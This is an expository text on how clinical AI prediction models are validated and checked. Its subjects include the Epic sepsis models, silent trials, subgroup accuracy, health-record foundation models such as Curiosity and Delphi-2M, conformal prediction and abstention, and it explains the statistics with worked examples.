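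Even when a model's AUROC remains high at new sites, its alerts may be of little use. *External Validation of Epic* (2026) tested another Epic model, which predicts opioid use disorder or overdose, on about 700,000 patients in three health systems. The AUROC was 0.815, but the model flagged only 185 of the 2,362 patients who later had one of these outcomes, a sensitivity of 8%. Of the patients it flagged, 93% had neither outcome. External validation therefore has to test the model at the threshold the hospital will use.

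### Counting only predictions made before doctors acted

The 2021 study left open whether the sepsis model gave doctors any new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

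| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order suggesting that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate, a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is. A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders one of them, so the first order shows roughly when the suspicion arose. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, that order came before the patient met the criteria.

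Suppose a patient develops a fever at noon. At one o'clock the doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. At two o'clock the model's score crosses the alert threshold, and at three the patient meets the formal criteria. A conventional test counts this as a correct warning an hour in advance. But antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so the score may have risen because the doctor ordered them. If testers discard every prediction after one o'clock, the model gets credit only for high scores that came before the doctor acted. Good accuracy on those earlier predictions would mean the score carried information the doctor had not yet acted on.

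At Michigan, the Epic Sepsis Model failed this test. Its AUROC of 0.47 was slightly worse than guessing, and its positive predictive value of 5% was about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis. An early alert was therefore practically useless for predicting whether a patient would develop sepsis. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes one of the researchers, Jenna Wiens, who suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence of the model's benefits for patients.

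Early predictions are harder for any model, so the fall from 0.87 to 0.47 doesn't measure how much the model had relied on doctors. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders in their records when the first suspicious order came, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. So Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. With the same cut-off, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the fall in Epic's AUROC at this step might therefore have happened even if the model hadn't relied on orders.

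The scoring method may also have lowered both results. Kamran and colleagues gave each stay the highest score that the model produced before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and had far more chances to receive a high score. If a healthy patient has a 1% chance per hour of crossing the threshold, the chance of doing so at least once is

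1 − 0.99^5 = 5% over 5 hours

1 − 0.99^86 = 58% over 86 hours

A model whose hourly scores are somewhat informative could therefore look worthless when the two groups' windows differ so much in length. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that external studies of the Epic Sepsis Model have reported AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, and criticises most studies of such models for not evaluating them comprehensively.

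The time of an order is also only a rough guide to what a doctor was thinking, because some doctors suspect sepsis long before they order anything, and others may order a lactate test as a routine precaution. Even so, hospitals need to know whether the alert would come early enough to change what a doctor does, and the cut-off comes closer to measuring this than a conventional accuracy score does.

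### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. It is also trained to predict a different outcome, sepsis under the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ damage.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The old version, scored on the same patients without this restriction, reached 0.65 to 0.84. On this evidence, the new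 version gives some warning before doctors act.

The sepsis model still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. The developer advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't back yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

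The study's results may also be partly circular, because staff at all four sites were already seeing the new version's alerts. Under the researchers' version of Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both, and the patient could then count as a sepsis case that the model had predicted correctly. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version went live, which is reassuring. Wong and colleagues write that silent testing of both versions would have been ideal but was not feasible, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for care.

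The first version of the model remained in use even though the second had better results. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Silent trials

Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, tested the second version silently before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The researchers trained the model on about 250,000 of the system's visits from 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient in nine hospitals every 15 minutes. The software stored the scores without showing them to clinicians, so the scores could not influence who received antibiotics or who counted as having sepsis.

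In the analysis of 198,494 visits, the model's AUROC was 0.89 when sepsis was defined by Sepsis-3, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two other official US definitions, although the patients were the same. A hospital comparing two sepsis models therefore has to check that their developers used the same definition.

The team also applied Kamran and colleagues' cut-off, discarding predictions made after the first blood culture or antibiotic order. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, this made no difference. It was a weak test, because the study dated Sepsis-3 onset from the culture or antibiotics, so the original analysis had already left out most such predictions. A cut-off at the first lactate order was stricter and reduced the AUROC to 0.75. The model still did much better than guessing, but much of its apparent accuracy came from predictions made after a doctor had ordered the lactate test.

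A silent trial also shows how much work the alerts would create. At one threshold Dutta and colleagues examined, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours before onset, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. These figures imply that it would have flagged about 42,000 visits in 24 weeks, or 250 a day across the nine hospitals. Before anyone receives an alert, managers can decide whether they have enough nurses to handle that many.

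Some faults appear only when a model runs on live data. A research dataset may list a blood result under the time the nurse took the sample, although the laboratory reported it two hours later. A model tested on that dataset would have used a result that no doctor had yet seen. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) recommends using a silent evaluation to measure such delays, missing data and changes over time.

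Few silent trials of models that use health records have been published, and most concern a single outcome. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicts children's length of stay. The trial covered 1,052 admissions. In Amsterdam, software calculates each morning how likely that day's heart patients are to die or have an unplanned hospital stay within two years. It stores each patient's risk with the five factors that most influenced it, but *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (2026) does not yet report results from the silent run. Nobody appears to have published a silent trial of a broad model such as Curiosity or Delphi-2M.

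A review led by Adelaide University researchers found no clear guidelines for silent trials and large differences in how teams run them and what they measure (Adelaide University, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026). A hospital told that a model has passed a silent trial should therefore ask how long the trial lasted, which patients it included and which outcomes the team had agreed in advance to measure.

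### Accuracy for different groups of patients

The Massachusetts trial also shows why an average can mislead. The overall AUROC against Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and by race it was 0.88 for white patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.92 for Black patients. But among patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department, who made up about three quarters of the sepsis cases, it was only 0.75. The overall figure was higher because 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Very few of them had sepsis, and they were easy to tell apart from very sick patients, so a doctor on a ward who relied on the overall figure would expect too much of the model.

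This also complicates comparisons between groups. If more people in one group visit the emergency department with minor problems, the model will have more easy cases in that group and a higher AUROC, even if it is no better at detecting sepsis in the sickest patients. Testers should therefore compare groups within the same setting, for example Black and white patients who were both admitted.

Results can be meaningless when a group has very few cases. The trial included 1,397 obstetric admissions, with only one case of sepsis under each of two definitions. The AUROC was 0.04 under one definition and 0.80 under the other. Both figures had narrow confidence intervals, but one case is too few to establish how well a model detects sepsis in pregnant women. A hospital with a large maternity unit should treat the model as untested there.

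Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *FoMoH*, also divided patients at a New York medical centre into three groups by how many days a year they had contact with the health system. This grouping is particularly relevant to health-record models because people with little contact have sparse records. Differences in accuracy between the groups were largest for conventional models trained for a single task and smaller for the broad models, which had first learned from millions of records.

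A subgroup audit can't find a fault in the outcome itself, such as the use of cost as a stand-in for illness.

### How far the broad models have been tested

Delphi-2M has had a more demanding test than most broad models. Shmatko and colleagues used UK Biobank records up to July 2020 to predict diagnoses between July 2021 and July 2022, and the average AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.76 for held-out volunteers. The one-year gap makes prediction harder because it excludes diagnoses that closely follow a recent illness. The test included people whose earlier records the model had trained on, so it mainly shows how well the model performs in a later period.

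The further drop to 0.67 in the Danish test, which used the model unchanged, is small considering how many things differed at once. UK Biobank volunteers are wealthier and better educated than the average Briton, while the Danish registers cover the whole population. The model mostly predicted the same diseases well in both countries, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two sets of scores. This is good evidence that many of the learned patterns hold outside the Biobank. It doesn't show that the predicted risks are calibrated for Danes. Denmark, like Britain, is a rich European country with public healthcare, so the test also doesn't show how the model would perform in India or the United States.

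In *DT-Transformer*, Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026) built a similar model from the records of 1.7 million patients at Mass General Brigham. In a test they call prospective, they gave the model records up to the end of 2022 and had it predict diagnoses that first appeared in 2024. The test used data that had already been collected, so it was not a silent trial. The median AUROC was 0.713, compared with 0.871 for predicting the next diagnosis in held-out patients.

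Most of that difference comes from predicting further ahead. The next diagnosis followed after a median of 42 days, while the 2024 diagnoses came one to two years after the records ended. In held-out patients, the AUROC had already fallen to 0.767 at one year and 0.733 at two, so the change of period may have lowered the AUROC by only about 0.02 to 0.05. But for deaths in 2024, the model scored 0.693, lower than the 0.716 from age and sex alone. Predictions were also less accurate for men than for women, and the gap widened over longer periods.

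The evidence for Curiosity is narrower. *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model* (2026) tested it on 3,000 adults discharged from emergency departments in 2022 after treatment for abdominal pain. The main task was to predict who would return and need admission within 30 days, as 4.1% did. Curiosity's AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.70 for XGBoost models trained specifically for the task. It also correctly predicted which of 36 possible courses a patient would follow in 45.9% of cases, compared with 41.0% for XGBoost. Its simulated probabilities for each step differed from the observed frequencies by a median of 1.3 percentage points.

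This is a clear advantage on a useful question, but the test patients and Curiosity's training data both came from Cosmos. The researchers excluded anyone in the training set, but the model had probably learned from other patients at the same hospitals. The first version's training data also run from 2012 to April 2025, so when Curiosity predicted what would happen to a patient in 2022, it had already learned from other patients' records from the following three years, which is impossible in real use. The study is a test on held-out patients and cannot replace external validation.

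How much this matters depends on where hospitals will use the model. Epic offers tools based on Cosmos only to health systems that contribute data, so Curiosity's users will resemble the hospitals in the test more than an outside hospital would. A test on a later period therefore seems more urgent than a test in another country. Epic could also train a version without data from, say, 30 of the 310 health systems and test it on those 30, which would show what performance a newly joined hospital should expect.

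A larger gap is that the first paper by Waxler and colleagues did not examine whether Curiosity is less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. Curiosity's developers still listed such checks as future work in November 2026. The paper's average scores could hide poor results for minorities or for people with rare combinations of diseases. For some tasks, such as predicting asthma attacks, the researchers also added patients who had the event where necessary, so that at least 500 of about 5,000 patients had it. This doesn't bias the AUROC, but it makes a flag look more reliable than it would be in a clinic where the event is rarer.

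### Moving a model to another hospital

Pang and colleagues trained six broad models on records from Columbia University's medical centre and compared them on 14 tasks, including predicting death in hospital, readmission and the onset of 11 diseases. They also tested a version of one model, Mamba, that Stanford researchers had trained on Stanford's records. For each task, they left each model unchanged and fitted a logistic regression to the list of numbers it computed for each patient.

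The Stanford copy did worse than the same type of model trained at Columbia. For osteoporosis and one form of leukaemia, it also did worse than conventional models based on simple counts of past events. The researchers suggest that the two hospitals' patients differed and that the copy did not recognise many of Columbia's codes. They could not test another Stanford model because they did not know which units its laboratory values used. Even the broad models trained at Columbia often did worse than the conventional ones on rare diseases.

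Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, report more success moving a model to a new site. They trained it on records from Taiwan and several US states after translating them all into shared codes. Without this step, a drug such as paracetamol might have one code in the American data and hundreds in the Taiwanese data. They tested the model on Stanford patients, giving it between 1 and 128 local examples of each disease to learn from. It predicted new diagnoses better than an earlier model trained on millions of Stanford's own records.

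The two studies are compatible if much of the difficulty lies in translating codes and adjusting the model to local patients. But the hospital then has to test the adjusted version before using it.

### Tests for recording artefacts

External validation reveals an artefact only if the new hospital lacks it. Doctors everywhere order more tests for patients they are worried about, so a model that relies on those orders can do well in every country. Testers who suspect a particular artefact need a test designed for it.

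One way to test whether a model relies on a suspicious signal is to remove that signal. To check how much Delphi-2M's septicaemia predictions depend on whether the Biobank has a person's hospital data, a tester could repeat the accuracy test using only volunteers whose hospital data are available. Availability can't help the model within that group, so any remaining accuracy must come from something else. The tester could also delete all hospital diagnoses from some records and see how far the predictions fall, although some of the fall would reflect the loss of real medical information.

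In *Why zero shot clinical predictions are risky*, Bedi, Fries and Shah recommend "shortcut audits", which check whether a model's forecasts rely on administrative entries, such as discharge codes, rather than on medical conditions. The cut-off before clinical suspicion is a similar test that researchers could use for other diseases. To test Curiosity on pancreatic cancer, for instance, they could discard every prediction made after the first abdominal scan or referral to a specialist. This would help show whether its early flags came before doctors suspected a tumour.

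Testers can also check the model against a more accurate record of who has a disease. Suppose 100 patients have the disease but only 60 of them receive its billing code. A model flags 54 of these 60 and 6 of the other 40. Its sensitivity is 54/60, or 90%, when measured against the codes. If clinicians read all the charts and identify all 100 patients, its sensitivity is 60/100, or 60%. Testers using the codes would also wrongly count the 6 uncoded patients as false alarms.

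Reading charts takes so long that large studies use rules instead. Pang and colleagues used validated sets of rules for their 11 diseases rather than diagnosis codes alone. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their automated definition of sepsis agrees imperfectly with physicians' chart review, the standard method. Dutta and colleagues checked their definitions by reading 35 randomly chosen records. That is enough to expose a badly broken rule, but even if all 35 had been correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 8%.

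A hospital could have clinicians read a few hundred charts at moderate cost. The sample should include patients the model did not flag, because any missed cases would be among them.

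## How can a conclusion about one patient be checked?

A model that passes every accuracy test will still be wrong about some patients. If 14% of the patients it flags have the disease, a clinician can't tell from that figure whether this patient is one of them. The clinician can look for new evidence about the patient. Software can estimate how much of the model's result is due to chance, whether the patient resembles those the model learned from, and whether an error in the record could have changed the result.

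### Testing for the disease

The most direct check is a test for the disease itself. The strength of a positive result as evidence is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of ill patients who test positive / share of patients without the disease who test positive

Take an invented scan that is positive in 90% of patients with the disease and 9% of patients without it, which gives a ratio of 10. To combine this with the model's 14%, one converts the risk into odds, the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it:

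odds before the scan = 0.14 / 0.86 = 0.163

odds after a positive scan = 0.163 × 10 = 1.63

probability after a positive scan = 1.63 / (1 + 1.63) = 62%

A negative scan has a ratio of 10/91, or 0.11, and lowers the risk to just under 2%. Either result changes the estimate substantially, and the clinician doesn't need to know why the model flagged the patient.

The calculation assumes that the scan gives false positives as often among flagged patients as among everyone else. That assumption fails if the model has already used related results. For example, it might have flagged many people because their liver blood tests were abnormal, and the harmless conditions that disturb those tests might also tend to produce false positive scans. Of the 575 flagged patients in the earlier example, 80 were ill, and the scan finds 72 of them. If the scan is wrongly positive in 9% of the other 495, there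 are about 45 false positives and the probability of illness after a positive scan is 62%. If that rate is 30%, there are about 149 false positives and the probability is only 33%. In the extreme case, the added evidence is a blood result that the model has already taken fully into account, and the risk stays at 14%.

A clinician can limit this problem by choosing a test that measures something different from the model's inputs, such as a biopsy after a flag based on blood tests. Researchers would have to measure the test's likelihood ratio among patients the model has flagged to get an accurate figure.

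### How much of the estimate is chance

Estimates from simulated timelines contain random error, because each new batch of timelines is different. The typical size of this error is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the risk according to the model and n is the number of timelines. With a risk of 10% and 60 timelines, it is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 60) = 0.039, or about 4 percentage points. Nearly all batches for such a patient would give an estimate between 3% and 18%. The 12.5% risk of COPD in the earlier example came from 56 usable timelines and has a standard error of 4.4 points, so a clinician should read nothing into the difference between 12.5% and 10%.

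Random error can also decide whether the software flags a patient. Waxler and colleagues used 40 timelines and a 10% threshold for groups of similar diseases. With those settings, if all the timelines are usable, a patient whose risk is 5% according to the model will be flagged about 14% of the time, and a patient whose risk is 15% will go unflagged about 13% of the time. Running the software again would often show that a flag was due to chance.

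Waxler and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of timelines and began to level off at around 64, though the extent varied by task. For a single patient, 64 may still be too few, because the accuracy scores summarise thousands of predictions and can level off while individual estimates still vary by several percentage points. Halving the error in one estimate takes four times as many timelines. For a patient with a 10% risk, reducing the error to 1 percentage point takes 900 timelines.

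The problem is worse for the new diseases in Curiosity's test. Estimates from 60 timelines move in steps of 1.7 percentage points, and all of these diseases were rarer than that. For alcohol use disorder, where the average risk was 0.3%, a patient at average risk would get an estimate of zero 84% of the time, and a patient at three times that risk would still get zero 58% of the time. An estimate of zero is compatible with a risk of up to about 5%.

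### SCOPE and REACH

*Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get finer estimates from models of this kind. At every step of a timeline, the model calculates the probability that the outcome comes next, but the usual method, counting timelines, doesn't use these probabilities.

The first method, SCOPE, adds up the outcome's probabilities along each timeline. Suppose a timeline contains three moments at which a stroke could happen, with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 1%, and no stroke happens. Counting scores this timeline 0%, while SCOPE scores it 4%. If the model had drawn a stroke at the second moment, counting would give 100%. SCOPE would give 3%, because it stops adding when the outcome occurs. Over many timelines the two methods have the same average, but for a rare outcome SCOPE's scores usually vary much less.

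The second method, REACH, prevents the model from drawing a stroke at all and notes how likely a stroke would have been at each step. It then calculates the chance of at least one:

1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99) = 3.95%

SCOPE's scores can exceed 100%. If an outcome has a 60% probability at one moment and 50% at the next, and it doesn't occur at the first, SCOPE gives 110% and REACH gives 80%. Capping SCOPE at 100% would make its estimates too low on average. Solo and colleagues prove that REACH never has more random error than counting or SCOPE for the same number of timelines. But for each outcome, REACH has to regenerate the rest of every timeline in which that outcome occurred, whereas SCOPE can use one batch of timelines for any number of outcomes. The extra work is smallest for rare outcomes, where REACH is most useful.

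Solo and colleagues tested both methods with a model that predicts outcomes from the first 24 hours of a hospital stay. The tests covered 11 outcomes in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, and ten of the same outcomes at the University of Chicago. They measured how many tokens each method had to generate to come within 0.01 of the AUROC from counting 100 timelines. The methods typically reduced the number of tokens by a factor of 2.5 to 3.4. For severely raised blood sodium, the factor was more than 80 in Boston and about 10 in Chicago. For admission to intensive care in Boston, neither method reduced the number. Solo and colleagues suggest that earlier entries usually signal that clinicians will make this decision, which leaves little uncertainty for the new methods to remove.

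Either method would need some adaptation to work with Curiosity, because both require the outcome to be a single token and a diagnosis in Curiosity can take up to three. A better estimator also cannot correct errors in the model itself. If the model exaggerates a patient's risk of COPD, REACH will only estimate that exaggerated risk more precisely.

### Sets of possible diagnoses

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that includes the right one for a chosen share of patients. It works with any model that gives each possible diagnosis a probability. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts with n reference patients who have known diagnoses and were not used to train the model.

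1. For each reference patient, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. To include the right diagnosis in a share c of patients, multiply (n + 1) by c, round up, and take the score at that position as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.

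Suppose a hospital has nine reference patients and wants 80% of its sets to contain the right diagnosis. The patients' scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.70, and each set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

| Diagnosis | Model's probability for the new patient | Score | In the set? |
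|---|---|---|---|
| Gallstones | 44% | 0.56 | Yes |
| Pancreatic cancer | 31% | 0.69 | Yes |
| Chronic viral hepatitis | 15% | 0.85 | No |
| Alcoholic liver disease | 10% | 0.90 | No |

The software returns two possible diagnoses, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. A clinician who saw only the top diagnosis might have stopped at gallstones, but one who sees both has reason to order a test that can distinguish them.

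The method works because the score for the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among the reference patients' scores, provided the new patient comes from the same population. It therefore has an 80% chance of falling in the first eight. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will produce long sets. But the set can contain only diagnoses the model considers, so a patient with a fifth disease would get a wrong set at any threshold.

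### A guarantee for the group

The 80% is an average over patients. Likewise, a set of diseases given at 95% confidence has a 95% chance of including the right one only for a patient picked at random. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) leaves out that condition when it explains a set of two diseases at 95% confidence as meaning that the patient has one of them with 95% probability, and most clinicians would read it the same way. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are straightforward and get a correct set 95% of the time, while the other 200 have several illnesses and get one 70% of the time. Then 760 + 140 = 900 of the sets are correct, or 90% overall, but a clinician who relied on that 90% when treating one of the 200 would trust the set too much.

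Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, cite a mathematical result that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee useful sets for every individual patient. They also tested the standard method on MIMIC-IV, with patients grouped by race, sex and insurance. Over 20 runs, its sets included the correct answer 91% of the time on average, close to the target of 90%, but the figures for individual groups differed from the target by an average of 27 percentage points.

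A hospital can set a separate threshold for each group, which helps if the groups are large. When Zhong and colleagues did this for every combination of the three characteristics, the average set grew from 1.2 answers to 2.8, and the groups still missed the target by about 20 points. Their own method pools reference data across patients for whom the model makes similar errors. It reduced the gap to 0.8 points, with an average of 1.1 answers per set.

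A study by You and colleagues grouped intensive-care patients by whether staff had recorded a particular measurement, since missing data can make predictions less reliable. The models predicted whether patients would die in hospital, and a prediction set containing both "died" and "survived" was inconclusive. Using a separate threshold for each group brought the worst-served group closer to the target in all six combinations of dataset and model, by a median of 1.9 points. But when the researchers examined the hospitals in the larger dataset one at a time, the benefit shrank for all three models and disappeared for one. In the pooled results, sets that were right too often at one hospital had offset sets that were wrong too often at another.

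Groups can also be defined by diagnosis. If 5% of patients have pancreatic cancer, software could leave it out of the set for every patient who has it and still be right 95% of the time overall. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) guards against this by setting separate thresholds for Parkinson's disease, similar disorders and healthy people. If a diagnosis has too few reference patients, the software always includes it in the set, which is safe but not very informative.

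*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) gives the minimum for a 95% target as 19 reference patients per group. That is enough for the formula to produce a threshold, but hardly enough to rely on. The guarantee is an average over all the reference samples a hospital might have drawn, but a hospital normally draws one and keeps using it, so its results can fall short of the target. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with images of bowel tissue. With a target of 90% and 10 reference images, 19% of the samples produced sets that included the right answer less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, such failures disappeared.

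Reference patients from elsewhere may be useless. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models of chronic kidney disease with a target of being right for 90% of patients. Four met the target on patients from the original dataset, but all five were right for only 21% to 25% of patients in a sample from MIMIC-IV. A hospital that wants to use conformal prediction therefore needs its own reference patients with verified diagnoses, and must replace them as its patients change.

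### When the software gives no answer

Software can also abstain and leave the decision to a clinician, for example when the patient, or the data about the patient, is unlike anything in training. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model that does this. Before calculating a risk, the model uses conformal prediction to compare the patient's data with stored examples from patients with and without sepsis. If the data fit neither group well enough, it labels the case "indeterminate".

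Across more than 6 million predictions, COMPOSER labelled about 20% as indeterminate for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. In intensive care at a second hospital, it raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. Not all of this reduction can be attributed to abstaining on indeterminate cases, because COMPOSER also handled missing data differently from the ordinary network.

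Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest separating the possible reasons a case is indeterminate, so that a patient with too little data could get more blood tests. This would be better than a low score, which can look reassuring when it only reflects missing results.

Software can also abstain when the model is uncertain. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested this for 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. Setting aside the least certain predictions lowered accuracy, when it should have raised it. Averaged over different levels of abstention, the AUROC fell from 0.681 to 0.625 for a model that used health records and from 0.739 to 0.705 for one that also used chest X-rays.

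Part of the reason is how uncertainty is measured. The usual measure is highest at a predicted probability of 50% and lowest near 0% or 100%. If the model gives a patient with a rare disease a 2% risk of having it, the software treats the prediction as confident, so it doesn't abstain and nobody reviews the mistake. It refers a patient at 40% to a clinician, who would probably have investigated anyway.

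Lechuga López and colleagues blame overconfidence about rare conditions. They report that among patients who had a condition, the combined model's probabilities were off by 49 percentage points on average, although its overall calibration error was only 2 points. That comparison overstates the problem. If a model predicts a 10% risk for 100 patients and 10 of them have the disease, it is perfectly calibrated, yet the first measure gives an error of 90 points for each of those 10. The fall in AUROC is more convincing evidence. Giving rare conditions more weight in training helped only slightly in most cases.

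Language models seldom decline to answer, even when they have the option. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, declined to answer 2.7% of medical questions and got 69% right. When the researchers altered the questions, its accuracy fell to 53%, but it declined to answer only 3.6% of them.

### What happened to similar patients

Epic offers clinicians two tools that draw on the records in Cosmos. Look-Alikes compares a patient with similar cases, and Best Care Choices for My Patient shows how similar patients responded to different treatments. According to Fierce Healthcare, clinicians used Look-Alikes 25,000 times in the year to August 2026, and nearly 60 organisations were using Best Care Choices.

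Similar cases give a clinician details to examine, which a probability alone does not. If most patients who resemble a woman with unexplained jaundice had gallstones, and the few with pancreatic cancer had all lost weight, the doctor knows to ask her about weight loss. But the comparison is weak evidence of whether the model's probability is accurate.

A patient may have few close matches in the records. If 3 of 20 similar patients developed the disease, the best estimate of the risk is 15%, but the true risk could plausibly be from 3% to 38%. Widening the search adds patients, but they resemble this one less. The estimate also depends on which features the software matches. Two people with the same age, diagnoses and drugs can differ in their family history or how ill they look, and the software can't match patients on facts that nobody recorded.

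Look-Alikes and Curiosity also both draw on Cosmos, so agreement between them is not an independent second opinion. If Cosmos lacks some patients' hospital records, those patients will appear healthy in both the model's data and the list of similar cases. The similar cases also don't show what Curiosity relied on, since it didn't look them up.

Comparing treatments is harder still, because doctors don't choose them at random. Suppose two drugs work equally well, with 95% of mild cases and 60% of severe cases recovering on either. If doctors give drug A to 80 mild and 20 severe cases, and drug B to 20 mild and 80 severe cases, 88% of patients recover on A and 67% on B. A display of "similar patients" that doesn't separate mild from severe cases would make A look much better. Best Care Choices uses observational data of this kind, so its results are a reason to consider a treatment and look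 for trials of it, but they don't establish that the treatment works better.

### Errors in the record and small changes to it

A model can draw the wrong conclusion if the patient's record is wrong. Before acting on a surprising estimate, a clinician can check with the patient whether the main diagnoses are correct, whether an old code records a disease that doctors later ruled out, and whether the patient received important care elsewhere. If the record lacks a stroke that was treated at another hospital, staff should add it and run the model again.

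Software can help find suspicious entries. In *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting*, Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues (2026) used the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients to flag treatment decisions that were unusual given how clinicians had managed past patients. A panel of experts assessed the results. False alerts were reasonably rare, and more unusual decisions were more likely to merit an alert. The same approach could flag a drug or laboratory value that doesn't fit the rest of a record before a model uses it, though an unusual entry may still be correct.

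Another check is to make a change that shouldn't matter and see whether the estimate moves. The design of Curiosity's first version suggests two such changes. Cosmos records only the date of a diagnosis, so Waxler and colleagues put diagnoses from the same day in random order. Software could reshuffle those diagnoses and run the model again. It could also move a laboratory value slightly, across the boundary between two tenths of the distribution, which changes the token even though the patient's condition is practically the same. If either change turns a 10% risk into 30%, the clinician has good reason to disregard both figures.

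Random error limits this check, as it does any comparison of edited records. With 60 timelines in each batch and estimates near 10%, only a change of about 11 percentage points or more would be detectable. Detecting a change of 2 points would take at least 1,700 timelines in each batch. Delphi-2M avoids this problem because it estimates risk without random draws.

A stable estimate can still be wrong. For example, the pneumonia models would have rated a patient with asthma as low-risk even after small changes to the rest of the record.

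### Predictions that only time can test

A scan can show whether a patient has a tumour today, but no test can confirm that the same patient has a 12% risk of heart disease over the next ten years. A scan of the heart's arteries might justify a higher or lower estimate, but that would also be a prediction. Even after ten years, the patient's outcome will not show whether the 12% figure was right.

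Researchers can check the model's calibration only across many patients. Curiosity's first version has about 13 years of data, so they can check its ten-year predictions only when those start from the first three years or so, when the records were still short and some treatments were different. A clinician who needs a ten-year risk today can compare the model's figure with a conventional score that researchers have tested over such periods. If the model gives 25% and the score gives 8%, the clinician can look in the patient's history for something the score leaves out. If nothing there explains the difference, the conventional score is safer to use because it is better tested, though the model may still be right.

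### When only flagged patients get tested

Confirmatory tests help individual patients, but they can mislead a hospital that later uses the results to judge the model. Of the 10,000 patients in the earlier example, 100 were ill, and the model flagged 80 of them along with 495 others. Suppose doctors give a perfect test to all 575 flagged patients and none of the 9,425 others. The records now show 80 cases, all of which the model flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. If 5 of the 20 missed patients later develop symptoms and get a diagnosis, the apparent sensitivity falls to 80/85, or 94%, which is still higher than the true sensitivity of 80%.

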